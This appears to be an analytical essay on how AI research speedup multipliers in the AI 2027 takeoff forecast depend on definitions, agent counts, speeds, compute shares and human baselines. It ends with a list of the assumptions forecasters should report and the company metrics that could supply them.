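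The wait would be about two weeks on FutureSearch's slower estimate for the gap, and a little under two months at the top of Lifland's interval. It would be longer if very fast agents need disproportionately more compute, as they do on the hardware Dean describes, or if cheaper agents depend on new chips. Still, on most of these assumptions, forecasts of "11x" and "30x" would describe almost the same events.

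This is probably the best answer to the objection, but it works only if a forecaster who changes the definition also changes the date. In the takeoff forecast that is easy to forget. Kokotajlo and Lifland take it as given that the first SC arrives in March 2027, the date in the scenario, although Kokotajlo's own median for it was 2028 and Lifland's was 2030. They then estimate how long humans would need to get from an SC to an SAR by considering what the SC might lack:

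- It may lack nothing, in which case it is already an SAR.
- It may need new training environments, for example ones in which it manages a research team or predicts the results of experiments.
- Training it in those environments may take more compute than the company has, so the company must first find more efficient methods.
- It may need a scientific advance, such as a way to learn from much less data.

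None of these cases concerns how many agents the company can run or how fast they are. That is reasonable, because the SC's definition already includes the same 30x requirements for number and speed, and a company that has met them once may not need to meet them again. But this means the requirements raise the multipliers in the takeoff forecast without adding any time to it. The time needed to meet them is counted only in the companion forecast of when the SC arrives.

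Lifland and Jurkovic include the 30-fold figures for copies and speed, and the 5% compute share, in the milestone whose date they estimate. *Superhuman Coding in AI 2027*, an account of FutureSearch's part in the forecast, similarly addresses what an AI would still need before it could do all the coding in AI research "at reasonable cost" and 30 times as fast as the best engineer. "Reasonable cost" is looser than 5% of compute, so the FutureSearch forecasters may have had a somewhat easier milestone in mind.

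Changing only the multiplier has large effects. If someone redefines the SAR with 10 and 10 but keeps March 2027 and all the human-only times, its multiplier falls from 25 to 11. The later multipliers fall too, because Kokotajlo and Lifland built them on the SAR's. They multiplied 25 by about 10 to get 250 for the superintelligent AI researcher (SIAR), because they expected its research taste to be two jumps of 3.25x better. They then multiplied 250 by 8 to get 2,000 for artificial superintelligence (ASI). Starting from 11, the same steps give 110 and 880.

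| Step | Human-only time | Calendar time with 30 and 30 | Calendar time with 10 and 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| SC to SAR | 4 years | 4.8 months | 6.6 months |
| SAR to SIAR | 19 years | 3.6 months | 8.1 months |
| SIAR to ASI | 95 years | 1.9 months | 4.4 months |
| Total | 118 years | 10 months | 19 months |

(The calendar times use the median human-only times and let the multiplier rise exponentially within each step, as the original simulation does. With 30 and 30, this closely matches the published medians for the last two steps.)

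The extra nine months are part of the forecast if the forecaster really expects the company to have fewer and slower agents in March 2027. If the forecaster has only changed a definition, the extra months are a mistake, and moving the milestones to earlier dates should remove them. The opposite mistake is to weaken the definition but keep the old multiplier, for example by applying the 25x to the December 2025 SAR.

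When AI Futures Project compared its old and new takeoff forecasts, it avoided this problem by starting both at the SC. On that basis, the new model gives a 38% chance of a takeoff at least as fast as the old median. Starting the new forecast at the Automated Coder would have added about a year to it and made the two models look more different than they are.

### The human baseline

A multiplier compares two speeds, so a company can raise it by speeding up its research with AI or by having a slower human staff in the comparison. Kokotajlo and Lifland point out that this becomes a serious problem once AIs are far better than people at research. The multiplier then depends heavily on the number and quality of the humans in the comparison, even though they no longer affect how fast the company's research goes.

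For example, suppose SARs do all of a company's research, 25 times as fast as its human staff would. If the company then dismisses half of its human researchers, its research continues at the same pace because the AIs haven't changed. But with an exponent of 0.32, the remaining staff would be only 80% as fast as the full staff, so the multiplier rises to 31. Dismissing nine in ten raises it to 52, and dismissing everyone makes it infinite because the human-only pace is then zero.

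Kokotajlo and Lifland prevent this by using OpenBrain's projected staff as the human baseline for every company. They fix the compute in the same way, because AIs can use large amounts of it better than people can, so a delivery of new chips would otherwise raise the multiplier. They call this the "least bad solution" they have found.

Using OpenBrain's staff as the baseline has an acknowledged drawback, which is that a company's multiplier no longer measures how much AI has sped up that company. Suppose a rival has as much compute as OpenBrain but only 500 researchers, compared with OpenBrain's projected 1,667. If the rival's AIs make research 25 times as fast as OpenBrain's staff would, they make it about 37 times as fast as the rival's own staff would. The rival's managers would notice the 37x speedup, although the 25x figure is better for comparing AIs.

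The same problem affects real measurements. The eightfold increase in code at Anthropic is in the average per active contributor, which the company defines as anyone who has contributed code in the past twelve months. Kwa notes that salespeople who start to code would bring the average down unless they wrote more than a typical engineer. If people who rarely code stopped contributing, the average would rise without anyone working faster, though Kwa doubts this has happened.

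Growth in compute can also look like an AI speedup. In an example from Kwa, a company's compute grows eightfold in two years while AI makes its researchers 3.5 times as productive. Greenblatt's rule also raises the growth in compute to the power 0.45. By that rule, the company's research becomes 5.1 times as fast, but AI accounts for only a factor of 2. The company could therefore accurately report a fivefold speedup in research without having reached the SC's 5x.

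Even a fixed baseline eventually stops working. Kokotajlo and Lifland expect AIs to make some discoveries that people could never have made, so the multiplier for those discoveries is infinite. They suggest reading very large figures, such as the scenario's multiplier of 1,000,000 by 2035, as a loose average of areas where AIs are 1,000 times as fast and areas where no comparison is possible.

### What a forecaster should report

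Readers can compare two multipliers only if they know the assumptions behind each. Besides the AIs' skill, a forecaster should give:

- the number of agents per human researcher, and the number of model instances in each agent
- the speed of each agent, on which tasks, compared with whom, and whether it includes nights and weekends
- the share of compute that the agents use, and the company's total
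- the human staff and the compute on the other side of the comparison
- the exponents, or some other rule for turning extra speed and numbers into progress.

How closely Greenblatt's estimate of 20x for AutomatedCorp matches the SAR's 25x depends on whether the agents' speed includes the advantage of working around the clock. AutomatedCorp has 50 agents for each NormalCorp employee, and each agent is 50 times as fast as an employee. With exponents of 0.6 and 0.32, reducing both numbers to the SAR's 30 turns the 20x into about 12.5x, half of the SAR's figure. However, Greenblatt's 50x speed includes a factor of 3 for working around the clock, and the SAR's 30x doesn't. If the SAR also gets that factor, its speed is 90x, and Greenblatt's estimate converts to about 24x, close to the SAR's 25x.

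Companies could supply some of this information. Chan, Padarath and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring AI R&D Automation*, propose 14 metrics for tracking how far AI has automated AI research and what effects this has. They didn't design the metrics for comparing multipliers, and the fit is only partial:

| Quantity | Closest proposed metric | What is missing |
|---|---|---|
| Number of copies | None | A count of agents at work |
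| Speed of each copy | Tests of AIs, people and mixed teams on the same research tasks | The time each takes, unless testers record it |
| Compute share | How the company divides its compute, including use by its own agents | Little, if the company also gives its total |
| Baseline staff | Number and seniority of researchers | The staff the company would have had without AI |
| Exponents | None | Experiments that vary labour or compute |

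The compute metric is the closest match. Chan and colleagues think companies could collect it fairly easily, since they already track their chips closely, but rate it as highly sensitive. In 2024, many leading companies stopped disclosing the compute they used for initial training. One suggestion is that companies report the metric confidentially to governments, perhaps with only industry-wide totals made public. Such totals would show whether agents were using more compute, but not whether any one company was running enough agents on 5% of its own compute. Agents' share of compute could also fall while they did more work, if each task needed less compute.

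The headcount metric records a company's actual staff. Chan and colleagues treat a falling headcount as a possible sign of automation, a change that a fixed baseline has to leave out. They add that headcount could rise for a while, because people may become more valuable until AI can do everything. A long enough record from before automation would let forecasters project the missing baseline. It would also help if companies counted researchers and engineers separately, as Cunningham and colleagues request, because the two published definitions of the SC differ on which group to count.

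Two of the other metrics would help check the multipliers. Software that tracks how researchers spend their time could show how much of the research cycle is coding, which largely determines the benefit of faster coding. Yearly reductions in the compute needed to reach a given test score would show how fast software is improving, but not how much of that improvement is due to AI.

*When AI Builds AI* (Toner, Beers and colleagues, 2026) reports on a July 2025 workshop where experts disagreed about whether automation would make AI progress accelerate or level off. It concludes that new evidence might not settle the matter, because the experts started from different assumptions about how AI research works. If forecasters listed all their assumptions, readers could at least see what kind of disagreement it is. Forecasters who estimate speedups of 5x and 25x for the same skill, copies, speed,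 compute share and baseline disagree about the exponents, which companies can run experiments on. If they assume different numbers of copies or different speeds, their estimates may be compatible.
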